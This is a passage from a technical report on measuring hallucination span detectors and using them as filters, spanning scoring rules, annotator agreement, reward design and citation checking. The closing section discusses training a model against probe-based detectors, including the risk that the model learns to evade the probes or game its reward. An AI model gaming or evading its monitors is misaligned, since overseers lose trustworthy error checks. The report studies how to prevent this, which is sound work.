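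A cut-off is strictest for short errors. With a cut-off of 0.75, a prediction that contains the ten-character label "six months" can have at most three extra characters, and one that contains a wrong value like "Miami" can have only one. This may explain some of the differences between error types in ToolHACE. GPT-4o's span F1 is 51% on values that contradict the tool's output, which are often short, and 78% on offers to do something that no available tool supports, which often fill a sentence. Its response-level scores for the same two types are much closer, at 55% and 59%.

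Huang and Lane used a lenient rule in their analysis of missed errors, counting any overlap as a match. When the judge marked too much, its spans were on average 23 words too long. A span 23 words too long would fail ToolHACE's cut-off unless the labelled span was longer than 69 words.

### Annotators scored against each other

People also choose different boundaries. In Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition, 43 teams built detectors to mark errors in answers in 14 languages. The organisers kept every annotator's marks, which makes it possible to measure how much these differences matter. The competition's paper, *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), reported high disagreement over spans.

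*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a paper from one of the teams, describes two kinds of label. The hard label covers text that more than half of the annotators marked, and the competition used IoU to score detectors against it. If three people mark "six months", "take six months" and "will take six months", the hard label is "take six months". The soft label covers anything that at least one annotator marked, and the competition measured how well a detector's probability for each character correlated with the annotators' marks. A detector can therefore earn credit for giving lower probabilities to words at the edge of an error.

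Belikova and Rykov used the English test set, which has 154 answers and 1,665 sets of marks, or about 11 per answer. They treated each annotator in turn as a detector and scored that person's marks against two references built from the other annotators' marks. The first contained the characters that a majority of them had marked, and the second contained every character that any of them had marked.

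DetEval-1D and CLEval-1D are adapted from research on finding text in images. DetEval-1D accepts a match if the prediction covers at least 80% of the label and at least 40% of the prediction lies inside the label. It also gives partial credit when one error is split into several spans or several are merged into one. CLEval-1D counts characters and subtracts a small penalty for splits and merges.

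| Measure | Against the majority | Against all marks combined | Narrower spans only | One character per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.057 |
| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.503 | 0.031 |
| DetEval-1D | 0.574 | 0.239 | 0.281 | 0.014 |
| CLEval-1D | 0.626 | 0.559 | 0.605 | 0.057 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

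In the 376 cases in the "narrower spans only" column, the annotator marked the same number of spans as the combined reference, but with tighter boundaries. Character F1 for these cases is 0.605, so boundary choices alone can lower it by about 40 points. Span Coverage F1 is 1 for these cases by design. When spans only partly overlap, Span Coverage F1 drops to 0.347, while character F1 is 0.664.

Tighter boundaries explain only some of the disagreement. In 6,280 pairs of annotations, both annotators marked something but their annotations were not identical. In 22% of these pairs, the only difference was that one annotator's spans lay inside the other's. The remaining pairs overlapped in other ways, had different numbers of spans or marked different text.

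The last column gives results for an artificial detector that marks a single character inside each labelled error. It covers 3.1% of the labelled characters on average, yet has a perfect Span Coverage F1. A developer who trained a detector on this measure alone could produce marks too small for an editor to use. Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 together with character F1 or IoU. That seems right, because Span Coverage F1 shows whether the marks fall inside labelled errors, and the other measures show how much of each error the marks cover.

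### Human agreement as a yardstick

These results give a rough standard for detectors. On this test set, a detector with a character F1 of 0.65 agrees with the majority about as well as a typical annotator does. An exact-span F1 of 0.29 looks poor but is equally good. With either score, many of the detector's unmatched flags may be real errors with different boundaries rather than false alarms.

One of Huang and Lane's detectors, GPT-5-mini with reasoning, comes close to human F1. It scores 0.642 on the same English answers, though they count words instead of characters and gave the model retrieved evidence. Its precision is 0.55 and its recall is 0.94, so it reaches that F1 by marking far too much text, and marking every word would give an F1 of up to 0.49.

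A detector that learned what most annotators mark could score well above the human agreement figure of 0.65, because a majority vote cancels out many individual quirks. The figure may not carry over to other datasets, and individual scores seem to vary widely even within Mu-SHROOM. If every annotator had an IoU of 0.561 on every answer, character F1 would be 0.72 instead of 0.65, so some of the agreement must be much better than average and some much worse.

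To find the human standard for a new dataset, researchers need several independent annotations of the same texts, scored with the same measure as the detector. Agreement on whole texts is a poor substitute. *HotelCheckSpan* (2026), which collects span judgements from people and language models, found that such agreement can hide disagreement about spans.

### Pooled scores and averages over texts

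One way to score spans is to pool the characters from all texts and calculate precision, recall and F1 once. Another is to calculate F1 for each text and average the results. Pooling gives long errors more weight. Among the Mu-SHROOM annotators, IoU against the majority was 0.561 when averaged over texts and 0.455 when pooled.

Averaging also requires a rule for texts with no errors. If the detector marks nothing in such a text, precision and recall are both 0/0. Researchers can score the text as 1, score it as 0 or leave it out.

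Suppose eight of ten texts are clean and the other two each contain a 20-character error. A detector marks one error exactly, misses the other, and wrongly marks 20 characters in one clean text. The table compares this detector with a program that never marks anything.

| Rule | Detector | Marking nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled characters | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average, unmarked clean text scores 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
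| Average, unmarked clean text scores 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average, clean texts left out | 0.50 | 0 |

Giving a detector a score of 1 when it flags nothing in a clean text rewards it for avoiding false alarms, but if most texts are clean, a detector that never flags anything also scores well. ToolHACE leaves clean texts out of the average, so false alarms in them don't lower the score.

*REFIND at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), another Mu-SHROOM entry, sets IoU to 1 when both the label and the prediction are empty. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) reports that the organisers also provided baseline results for marking everything and marking nothing, which show how much of a score comes from this convention.

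### Why one tagger scores 38.8% and 0.835

Niu and colleagues report a character F1 of 38.8% on RAGTruth summaries for their fine-tuned Llama-2-13B model. In SHAM-Bench, a Llama-2-13B tagger trained on RAGTruth has an F1 of 83.5% on RAGTruth summaries. From these figures, a reader might judge the same detector either poor or excellent.

The test data appear to be the same, since Niu and colleagues tested on 900 summaries (six for each of 150 source articles) and SHAM-Bench also has 900 RAGTruth summaries. Huang and Lane count words instead of characters, but that is unlikely to double a score.

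The averaging rule makes a much bigger difference. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the RAGTruth measure as a dataset-level F1, meaning it is pooled. SHAM-Bench averages over texts and seems to score an unmarked clean text as 1. Su and colleagues count 696 clean summaries out of 900, so marking nothing would score 0.773 under that rule, only 0.06 below the tagger's 0.835.

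Niu and colleagues' response-level results allow an estimate of their tagger's score under SHAM-Bench's rule. On summaries, the tagger had a precision of 64.0% and a recall of 54.9%, so it flagged 112 of the 204 summaries with errors and 63 of the clean ones, leaving 633 clean summaries unmarked. Those 633 alone give an average of 633/900, or 0.703. If the tagger had also marked every error perfectly in the 112 flagged summaries with errors, the average would be 745/900, or 0.828.

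So the change of rule accounts for 70% to 98% of the gap. It can't account for all of it because, even with perfect marking, the original tagger would score just under 0.835. The next table repeats the calculation for RAGTruth's other tasks and for LettuceDetect, using Kovács and Recski's published results for their larger model.

| Detector and texts | Published character F1 | Possible range under SHAM-Bench's rule | Actual SHAM-Bench F1 | Marking nothing |
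|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth tagger, summaries | 0.388 | 0.703–0.828 | 0.835 | 0.773 |
| RAGTruth tagger, answers | 0.582 | 0.730–0.870 | 0.865 | 0.817 |
| RAGTruth tagger, restaurants | 0.535 | 0.257–0.842 | 0.654 | 0.357 |
| LettuceDetect, summaries | 0.446 | 0.702–0.829 | 0.695 | 0.773 |
| LettuceDetect, answers | 0.644 | 0.746–0.883 | 0.833 | 0.817 |
| LettuceDetect, restaurants | 0.600 | 0.298–0.856 | 0.614 | 0.357 |

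LettuceDetect's scores support the explanation. They rise sharply on summaries and answers, which are mostly clean, and barely change on restaurant descriptions, which mostly contain errors. On summaries, its SHAM-Bench score is slightly below the possible range and lower than the score for marking nothing, so Huang and Lane's run must have flagged more clean summaries than Kovács and Recski's did.

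The RAGTruth tagger deviates in the other direction. Its summary score is above the possible range, and its score on answers is so close to the top of its range that the original tagger would have needed almost perfect spans to reach it. Huang and Lane probably ran a different version of the tagger or converted its output to spans differently. For example, ignoring phrases that don't appear word for word in the summary would remove some false alarms.

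The tagger may also have seen the test answers during training. Huang and Lane say it was trained on about 18,000 examples, but RAGTruth has only 17,790 responses, including 2,700 for testing. This could be loose wording. The tagger's score of 0.654 on restaurant descriptions is well below the top of the range, which suggests it had not memorised the test labels.

The arithmetic shows that the two figures use different scales and that the scoring rule alone can't produce 0.835 from the original tagger's results. The cause of the remaining difference is unknown. Neither figure summarizes the tagger well by itself, because the clean summaries it left unmarked don't count directly toward the 38.8% but count heavily toward the 0.835.

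### Does training on span F1 reward marking nothing?

The rule for clean texts matters even more when developers train a detector to maximise the score. Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on RAGTruth with reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 attempts for each text, and the reward for each attempt is its span F1. If the text is clean and the attempt marks nothing, the reward is 1. GRPO then subtracts the average of the 16 rewards from each reward, divides the result by their standard deviation, and makes the model more likely to produce the attempts that scored above average.

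This reward favours silence when the model is unsure. Suppose a text has a probability p of containing an error, and marking it would earn an average F1 of s if the error is real. Marking earns ps on average, while marking nothing earns 1 − p. Marking pays only if

p > 1 / (1 + s)

If s is 0.5, the model should mark a text only when the chance of an error is above two in three. Even with perfect span marking, the chance must be above one in two. Pooled F1 gives no such credit for leaving a text unmarked, and the threshold that maximises it is never above 0.5 for calibrated scores.

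Su and colleagues observed this bias. Attempts that marked nothing got higher adjusted rewards on average than attempts that marked something, and recall fell during training while precision stayed high. Reducing the reward for a correct empty answer from 1 to 0.5 wouldn't help in GRPO. If half the attempts on a clean text earn that reward and half earn 0, the standard deviation halves along with the reward, so the adjusted rewards don't change.

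Their solution, CAPO, halves the adjusted rewards for clean texts after this step. They also tested a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the reward for a correct empty answer does matter. The table gives averages over the three RAGTruth tasks for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.1% | 47.0% | 50.1% |
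| GRPO | 64.9% | 47.3% | 54.2% |
| CAPO | 62.9% | 51.2% | 55.9% |
| Variant, empty answer earns 0.1 | 53.6% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| Variant, empty answer earns 0.5 | 62.2% | 49.4% | 54.7% |
| Variant, empty answer earns 1 | 64.1% | 45.8% | 53.1% |

The last three rows are the clearest evidence that rewarding empty answers makes the model more cautious. As the reward rises from 0.1 to 1, precision goes up by more than 10 points and recall goes down by 6.5. (Su and colleagues' text describes this trade-off the wrong way round.)

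The model still marks errors, however. GRPO's recall is about the same as that of supervised fine-tuning, and its precision is nearly 11 points higher. CAPO's advantage over GRPO varies by task. On restaurant descriptions, it raises F1 from 56.3% to 60.4%, but on summaries F1 is 50.9% with CAPO and 51.2% with GRPO. The gain on answers is smaller than the variation between runs.

Su and colleagues treat the loss of recall as a fault because they evaluate the models by pooled F1. A developer who mainly wants to avoid false alarms may find the higher precision worth the lower recall. On summaries, GRPO has a precision of 68.7% and a recall of 40.9%, compared with 64.4% and 42.3% for CAPO.

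## What happens when detectors filter real outputs

Precision describes only the outputs that a detector flags. If a system removes those outputs, users see only the rest, so the developer also needs to know how many errors remain and how much good text the filter discards. A detector can miss most errors despite high precision or remove most of them despite low precision.

### Errors left and good output lost

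Suppose a filter removes everything the detector flags. With base rate π, recall r and false positive rate f, the outputs that get through are a share π(1 − r) that are errors and a share (1 − π)(1 − f) that are correct. So

error rate after filtering = π(1 − r) / (π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

good output lost, as a share of all outputs = (1 − π)f

With π = 0.1, r = 0.8 and f = 0.2, a filter applied to 1,000 outputs removes 80 of the 100 errors and 180 of the 900 correct outputs, so its precision is only 31%. Of the 740 outputs left, 20 are errors, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.7%. However, the correct outputs it removes make up 18% of the original 1,000.

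The odds of an error in the outputs that pass the filter are the starting odds multiplied by (1 − r)/(1 − f), where r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. The odds of an error in flagged outputs, which determine precision, are the starting odds multiplied by r/f. When f is small, 1 − f is close to 1, so the errors left at a given base rate depend almost entirely on recall. The next table compares three detectors at a base rate of 10%.

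| Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Error rate after filtering | Good output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% | 18% |
| 80% | 2% | 82% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 0% | 100% | 8.2% | 0% |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of ten barely changes the error rate, but it keeps the filter from removing a lot of good text. The detector with perfect precision removes no good text, though it isn't much use as a filter.

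The detector with 31% precision removes 2.25 good outputs for every error it catches, so it is worth using if an error that reaches a user does more than 2.25 times the harm of losing a good output. Losing an output may do little harm if the system can write another. If each new draft had the same chance of passing, this filter would require an average of 1.35 drafts per accepted output, but some prompts will probably fail repeatedly.

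### Which score matters for which use

| Use | Most relevant score |
|---|---|
| Blocking a whole text | Summary-level recall and false positive rate |
| Deleting a claim or phrase | Claim-level or span-level precision and recall |
| Choosing among drafts | How often the better draft for the same prompt gets the better score |
| Alerting a reviewer | Summary-level precision for the workload, span-level recall for where to look |

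Flagging the wrong sentence of a bad summary doesn't matter if the system blocks the whole text, but if the system deletes individual claims, the same mistake removes a true statement and leaves the false one in place. Deletion also needs accurate boundaries, since removing only "months" from "six months" makes the sentence worse.

False alarms matter less when a detector chooses among drafts than when it filters outputs. If it wrongly flags a paraphrase that appears in every draft, the choice doesn't change. An AUROC calculated across many prompts can be misleading for this use, because a detector may recognise hard prompts without being able to tell a good answer from a bad one on the same prompt.

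A reviewer can reject false alarms, so low precision mostly wastes time. Marked spans can also help reviewers find errors. In GenAudit's user study, participants found more of the wrong words with the tool than without it.

### Choosing between two answers

Niu and colleagues used their fine-tuned Llama-2-13B tagger to choose between answers from pairs of models with similar error rates, on the 450 prompts in RAGTruth's test set. Under one rule, they picked the answer with fewer marked spans. Under a stricter rule, they accepted only an answer with no marked spans, and gave no answer if both had some. Ties were broken at random. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published rates and rounded.

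| Models | Rule | Prompts answered | Error rate | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B | Random choice | 450 | 52.4% | 236 | 214 |
| Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B | Fewer marked spans | 450 | 41.1% | 185 | 265 |
| Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B | No marked spans | 328 | 19.3% | 63 | 265 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 | Random choice | 450 | 9.8% | 44 | 406 |
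| GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 | Fewer marked spans | 450 | 5.6% | 25 | 425 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 | No marked spans | 448 | 4.8% | 22 | 426 |

For the weaker pair, most of the fall from 52.4% to 19.3% comes from leaving 122 prompts unanswered. The strict rule still yields as many correct answers as the lenient one, so nearly all of the answers it withheld must have been wrong. Many were probably restaurant descriptions, since Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B made errors in 86% and 93% of those across the whole dataset.

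Almost all of the stronger pair's gain comes from choosing better outputs, because the strict rule leaves only two prompts unanswered. The strict rule gives it about four fewer errors than the lenient rule. Two refusals cannot explain all of that difference, so some of it must come from how ties were broken.

The true error rates are probably higher, because Yu and colleagues found many errors that RAGTruth's annotators had missed. Errors that the annotators tended to overlook would pass the filter and count as correct in the results.

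### Checking citations in tax judgments

A filter can be both precise and thorough when it has a narrow question to answer. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used DeepSeek V3 to extract legal issues from about 330,000 Italian tax-court judgments, along with the laws and cases cited for each issue. The model sometimes listed citations that weren't in the judgment, so a program checked each one against the text in up to three ways:

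1. It looks for the citation word for word, ignoring spaces, punctuation and capital letters.
2. It converts the citation to a standard legal identifier and looks for the same identifier among the judgment's own citations.
3. It looks for the document's number, with the year within 100 characters of it.

The program removes a citation that fails all three checks. General legal principles, such as proportionality, have no number or identifier, so the program keeps them only if they appear both in the text and on a list of 182 principles that the experts drew up.

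Two tax-law experts checked the results on 50 judgments. The model had produced 264 citations, 31 of them wrong. The filter removed 36, of which 29 were wrong, for a precision of 81% and a recall of 94%. The error rate fell from 11.7% to 0.9%, and the filter removed only 3% of the valid citations.

Legal principles account for much of that improvement. They made up 20 of the 31 errors but only 29 of the 264 citations, and the filter caught all 20. In 12 of those cases, the model had mislabelled a phrase rather than invented it: the phrase appeared in the judgment, but the experts didn't consider it a legal principle. For ordinary citations, the error rate fell from 4.7% to about 0.9%. That reduction is still large, but it rests on 11 errors, two of which the filter missed. Both were invented court decisions whose number and year happened to match figures in the judgment.

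The filter checks only whether a citation appears in the judgment, not whether it is relevant to the issue it's attached to. Judged against each expert's own list, about 73% of the citations left after filtering were relevant. Most of the others were real citations attached to an issue they didn't help decide.

### Screening peer reviews

On 1,161 real peer reviews from Lin and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 missed three of the 20 that contained errors and wrongly flagged three sound ones, while the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B missed none but wrongly flagged 252. Used as an automatic filter, Claude would lower the share of reviews with errors from 1.7% to 0.3% and discard three sound reviews. Qwen would lower it to zero but discard more than a fifth of the sound reviews, too many for a conference to accept.

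For a conference that has people to check the flags, Qwen's result looks better. They would read 272 reviews instead of 1,161 and find every error, at about 14 reviews per error. Lin and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could make the final decision. If Claude did this and gave the same verdicts as before, the two models together would again catch 17 errors, because Claude has to confirm each flag. Claude would process 889 fewer reviews, but the system would lose Qwen's extra recall.

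These false alarms were hard to predict from the main benchmark, which used planted errors. When Lin and colleagues trained the same model on reviews from one conference and tested it on planted errors from another, its precision was 87% on whole reviews. About half of those reviews contained errors, and the false positive rate works out at roughly 13%, compared with 22% on the real reviews. Even a 13% false positive rate would have given a precision of only about 10% at the real base rate, so the rarity of real errors explains most of the drop in precision.

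A separate check had a similar result. The fine-tuned detector ran on 13,803 reviews, and experts inspected 200 consecutive flags and confirmed 11. In some of the false alarms, the flagged claim was exaggerated and unsupported, but the reviewer had quoted it from the paper under review.

### Checking references in scientific papers

Several conferences now check submitted papers for references to work that doesn't exist. *HALLMARK* tests verifiers they might use. Its set of 2,526 references includes 14 types of error, such as invented papers, swapped author lists and titles that are one or two words off. Most of the errors are planted. The table shows results for five verifiers on the main development set of 1,119 references. The DOI lookup only checks that a paper's permanent identifier exists, and the language models answer without searching. The last column is calculated with the formula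 for the error rate after filtering.

| Verifier | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at a 2% base rate | Error rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% | 0.2% |
| DOI lookup | 22% | 4% | 9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% | 0.6% |

Gemini has the highest precision but would leave about five times as many errors per remaining reference as Claude. GPT-5.1 would leave fewer errors than Gemini but would throw out about 40% of the good references. None of these detectors is precise enough to justify rejecting a paper automatically. The 2% base rate is a guess and may be too high, since the rate *HALLMARK* measured on real submissions was indistinguishable from zero.

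#### Why searching made false alarms worse

Giving a model access to databases can increase false alarms. With up to five lookups per reference, GPT-5.1's recall rose from 84% to 97%, but its false positive rate rose from 41% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false positive rate rose from 13% to 43%. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, even though every database is missing some real references.

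In a simpler test of this rule alone, a program searched three databases for each reference's title and flagged the reference based on how many databases had no match.

| Rule | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from at least one database | 84% | 73% |
| Missing from most of them | 42% | 20% |
| Missing from all three | 25% | 5% |

The choice of rule changes the false positive rate by a factor of 15, even with the same search results. The strictest rule misses most errors because many wrong references give the title of a real paper with the wrong authors or venue, and finding those requires comparing the other details too.

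False positive rates also change over time. GPT-5.1's rose from 41% on papers from 2021–2023 to 76% on papers from 2024–2025, many of which appeared after its training data ended. Claude Opus 4.7's was 7% on both sets. But when the researchers repeated the original test four months later with the same prompt, settings and model name, Claude's false positive rate had risen from 7% to 15% and its recall from 75% to 91%. At a 2% base rate, its precision would have fallen from about 18% to 11%.

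#### The two-stage cascade

The best results in *HALLMARK* come from a two-stage cascade. A rule-based program called bibtex-updater first compares each reference with database records and marks it as verified, wrong or uncertain. Only the uncertain references go to a language model, which can make up to five lookups. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, the cascade had 99.0% recall and a 3.7% false positive rate, counting references that neither stage could settle as flagged. At a 2% base rate, precision would be about 35%.

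On the development set, the language model, Claude, contributed very little to this. The first stage settled 882 of the 1,119 references and passed the other 237 to Claude, which marked 151 as wrong, left 84 unsettled and cleared two. Since unsettled references counted as flagged, flagging all 237 without using Claude would have changed only two verdicts. The first stage had already cleared nearly all the correct references.

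The second stage was much more useful on biomedical references, which the program's rules fit poorly. On its own, the program left 108 of the correct references (71%) undecided. Claude cleared about 96 of them, and the cascade had a recall of 97.5% and a false positive rate of 19%.

The same team developed bibtex-updater and the benchmark together, and some of the benchmark's checks mirror the program's steps. *HALLMARK* therefore treats the scores of the program and the cascades as upper limits and leaves them out of the ranking. An audit found 52 real papers that earlier labels had wrongly marked as errors. The program had accepted 40 of them, which suggests that it doesn't just reproduce the benchmark's labels. Still, only a test on errors that someone else collected would show how much the shared design helped.

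The ranking also depends on what counts as a hallucinated reference. In four of the error types, the cited paper is real but some details, such as the venue, are wrong. If flags on these references count as false positives, bibtex-updater alone ranks above the cascade. This narrower definition of hallucination may well suit a conference that rejects papers over invented references, but an author checking a bibliography before submission would also want to know about a wrong venue.

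#### How conferences use the flags

A reference checker's false positive rate matters more when the decision is about whole papers. If mistakes are independent, as the any-flag formula assumes, bibtex-updater's rate of 5.1% would produce at least one false flag in 93% of papers with 50 correct references. To flag no more than 5% of these papers, the checker would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% per reference.

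ICLR (2026), a machine-learning conference with 19,525 valid submissions that year, ran an automatic checker that compared references with bibliographic databases and web search results. It describes the false positive rate as significant and gives the example of authors who had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs, who oversee the review of individual papers, checked the flags first, and the programme chairs then rechecked them all. At least three people reviewed each flagged paper. ICLR rejected papers with confirmed hallucinated references without further review, but let authors appeal.

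ACL, a conference on language processing, used a similar process on papers it had already accepted. Human experts checked all the automatic flags, and the conference then rejected over 100 papers for citing work that doesn't exist.

In both cases, the accuracy of the rejections depended on the human checkers, and the detector's precision mainly determined how much they had to check. But human checking doesn't improve recall, because nobody checks the references that the detector passes. Neither conference reported how many flags were false, so precision can't be calculated from these cases.

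### Filtering claims with a guarantee

Conformal filtering deletes claims from an answer until there is a set chance, such as 90%, that everything left is true. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced it for language models in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). It works with any detector that scores claims, even a poor one. With 99 labelled answers and a target of 90%, the steps are:

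1. Split each answer into claims, and have people label each claim as true or false.
2. Give every claim an error score.
3. For each answer, write down the lowest score of any false claim. This is the highest threshold that would still delete every false claim in that answer. An answer with no false claims gets an infinite value.
4. Sort the 99 values and use the tenth lowest as the threshold.
5. In new answers, delete every claim that scores at or above the threshold.

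The guarantee follows from a ranking argument. If the new answer comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its value is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when all the values are sorted. A false claim survives only if that value is among the ten lowest, which has a probability of at most 10%.

This guarantee applies to whole answers, so an answer with even one remaining false claim counts as a failure. Filtering can satisfy the guarantee even if it deletes true claims or leaves little or no text.

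The amount lost depends on the detector and on how common errors are. The table uses the first normal-curve detector from the section on probability theory, with an AUROC of 0.92. Each answer has 20 claims, and each answer with errors has two false claims.

| Target share of answers with no false claims | Correct claims lost if every answer has errors | Correct claims lost if one answer in five has errors |
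|---|---|---|
| 80% | 23% | 0% |
| 90% | 36% | 7% |
| 95% | 48% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% | 48% |

In the first case, with a 90% target, only 23% of the deleted claims are false. The filter meets the target by deleting many true claims along with them. Mohri and Hashimoto tested targets of 80% to 90% and kept most of the original text, which fits the table's middle range. A target of 99% would remove many true claims even with a good detector.

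#### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee no longer holds if the new answers differ from the labelled ones. Suppose a developer sets the threshold for the 90% target in the first case, and users then ask for longer answers that contain four false claims each. If the detector works as well as before, only 81% of the filtered answers will be free of false claims. If the answers stay the same length but the errors become more plausible, so that their average score drops from 2 to 1.5, the share falls to 76%. A provider can also shift the scores by updating the model behind a detector, as the change in Claude's verdicts in *HALLMARK* suggests.

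The guarantee also holds only on average over all prompts. A filter that succeeds on 98% of easy questions and 58% of hard ones meets a 90% target if four-fifths of the questions are easy. Someone who asks only hard questions gets much less protection than the target suggests. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of question would help, but each kind would then need its own labelled answers.

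If annotators overlook a false claim, the method counts it as true and may set the threshold too high to delete similar false claims. The 90% then refers only to errors the annotators would have noticed.

### Detectors as training rewards

A developer can also use a detector to train the model that writes the text, by rewarding outputs that the detector does not flag. The model then makes fewer errors, but the detector's precision may fall even if the model never learns to evade detection. Suppose a detector has 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate, and training removes three-quarters of the errors it can catch. The table shows the effect on 1,000 outputs, assuming correct outputs replace the wrong ones that training removes.

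| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the detector catches | 80 | 20 |
| Errors it misses | 20 | 20 |
| False alarms | 18 | 19 |
| Precision | 82% | 51% |
| Error rate with no filter | 10% | 4% |
| Error rate after filtering | 2.2% | 2.1% |

Training a model against a detector removes the errors that the detector can catch, so the remaining errors are harder for it to find. Someone who already filters outputs with the same detector gets almost no further reduction in errors from this training, but has to remove fewer outputs. The results will be worse if the model also learns to write errors that the detector misses.

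Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried this approach on Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, using probes on its internal activations. One probe finds the claims in the text and another estimates whether each is false. When a claim looks false, the model has to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and those scores are the reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search supplied the labels for training the probes. Using the probes as the reward cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini directly.

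The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 points of that came from the trained model making fewer errors in its first attempt, while 13 came from fixing or retracting claims and 35 from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The untrained model, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, reduced false claims by roughly 31%. So much of the benefit came from detecting and correcting errors while the model was writing, which doesn't require training against a detector.

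#### Did the precision hold?

On the trained model's answers, the monitoring probes had 85% precision and 56% recall when the system inserted corrections, and 88% and 61% when it didn't. Those are good results, but the training never rewarded the model for scoring well on these probes, so they show only that a detector can keep working while a model trains against a different one. Prasad and colleagues don't report precision before training at the same threshold, so the size of any change is unknown.

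The probes that supplied the reward are the more relevant test. When these probes chose among 32 attempts by the trained model, its corrections succeeded equally often whether the probes read the original model's activations or the trained model's. This suggests training hadn't distorted the activations the probes read. The comparison doesn't measure the probes' precision on the trained model's text, because the text came from the trained model in both cases.

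Gemini's grades are better evidence. The share of false claims that the model fixed or retracted rose during training, which wouldn't have happened if the model had only learned to score well on the probes. The model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't improve by saying less. However, Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data, so both the reward and the final test could miss errors that Gemini tends to overlook. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

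Two design choices probably helped. The reward probes ran on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't raise its reward just by changing its own activations. The reward also included separate scores for readability and relevance, which made it harder to exploit the probes with nonsense. Training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that a model might learn to evade the probes if it trained for longer.
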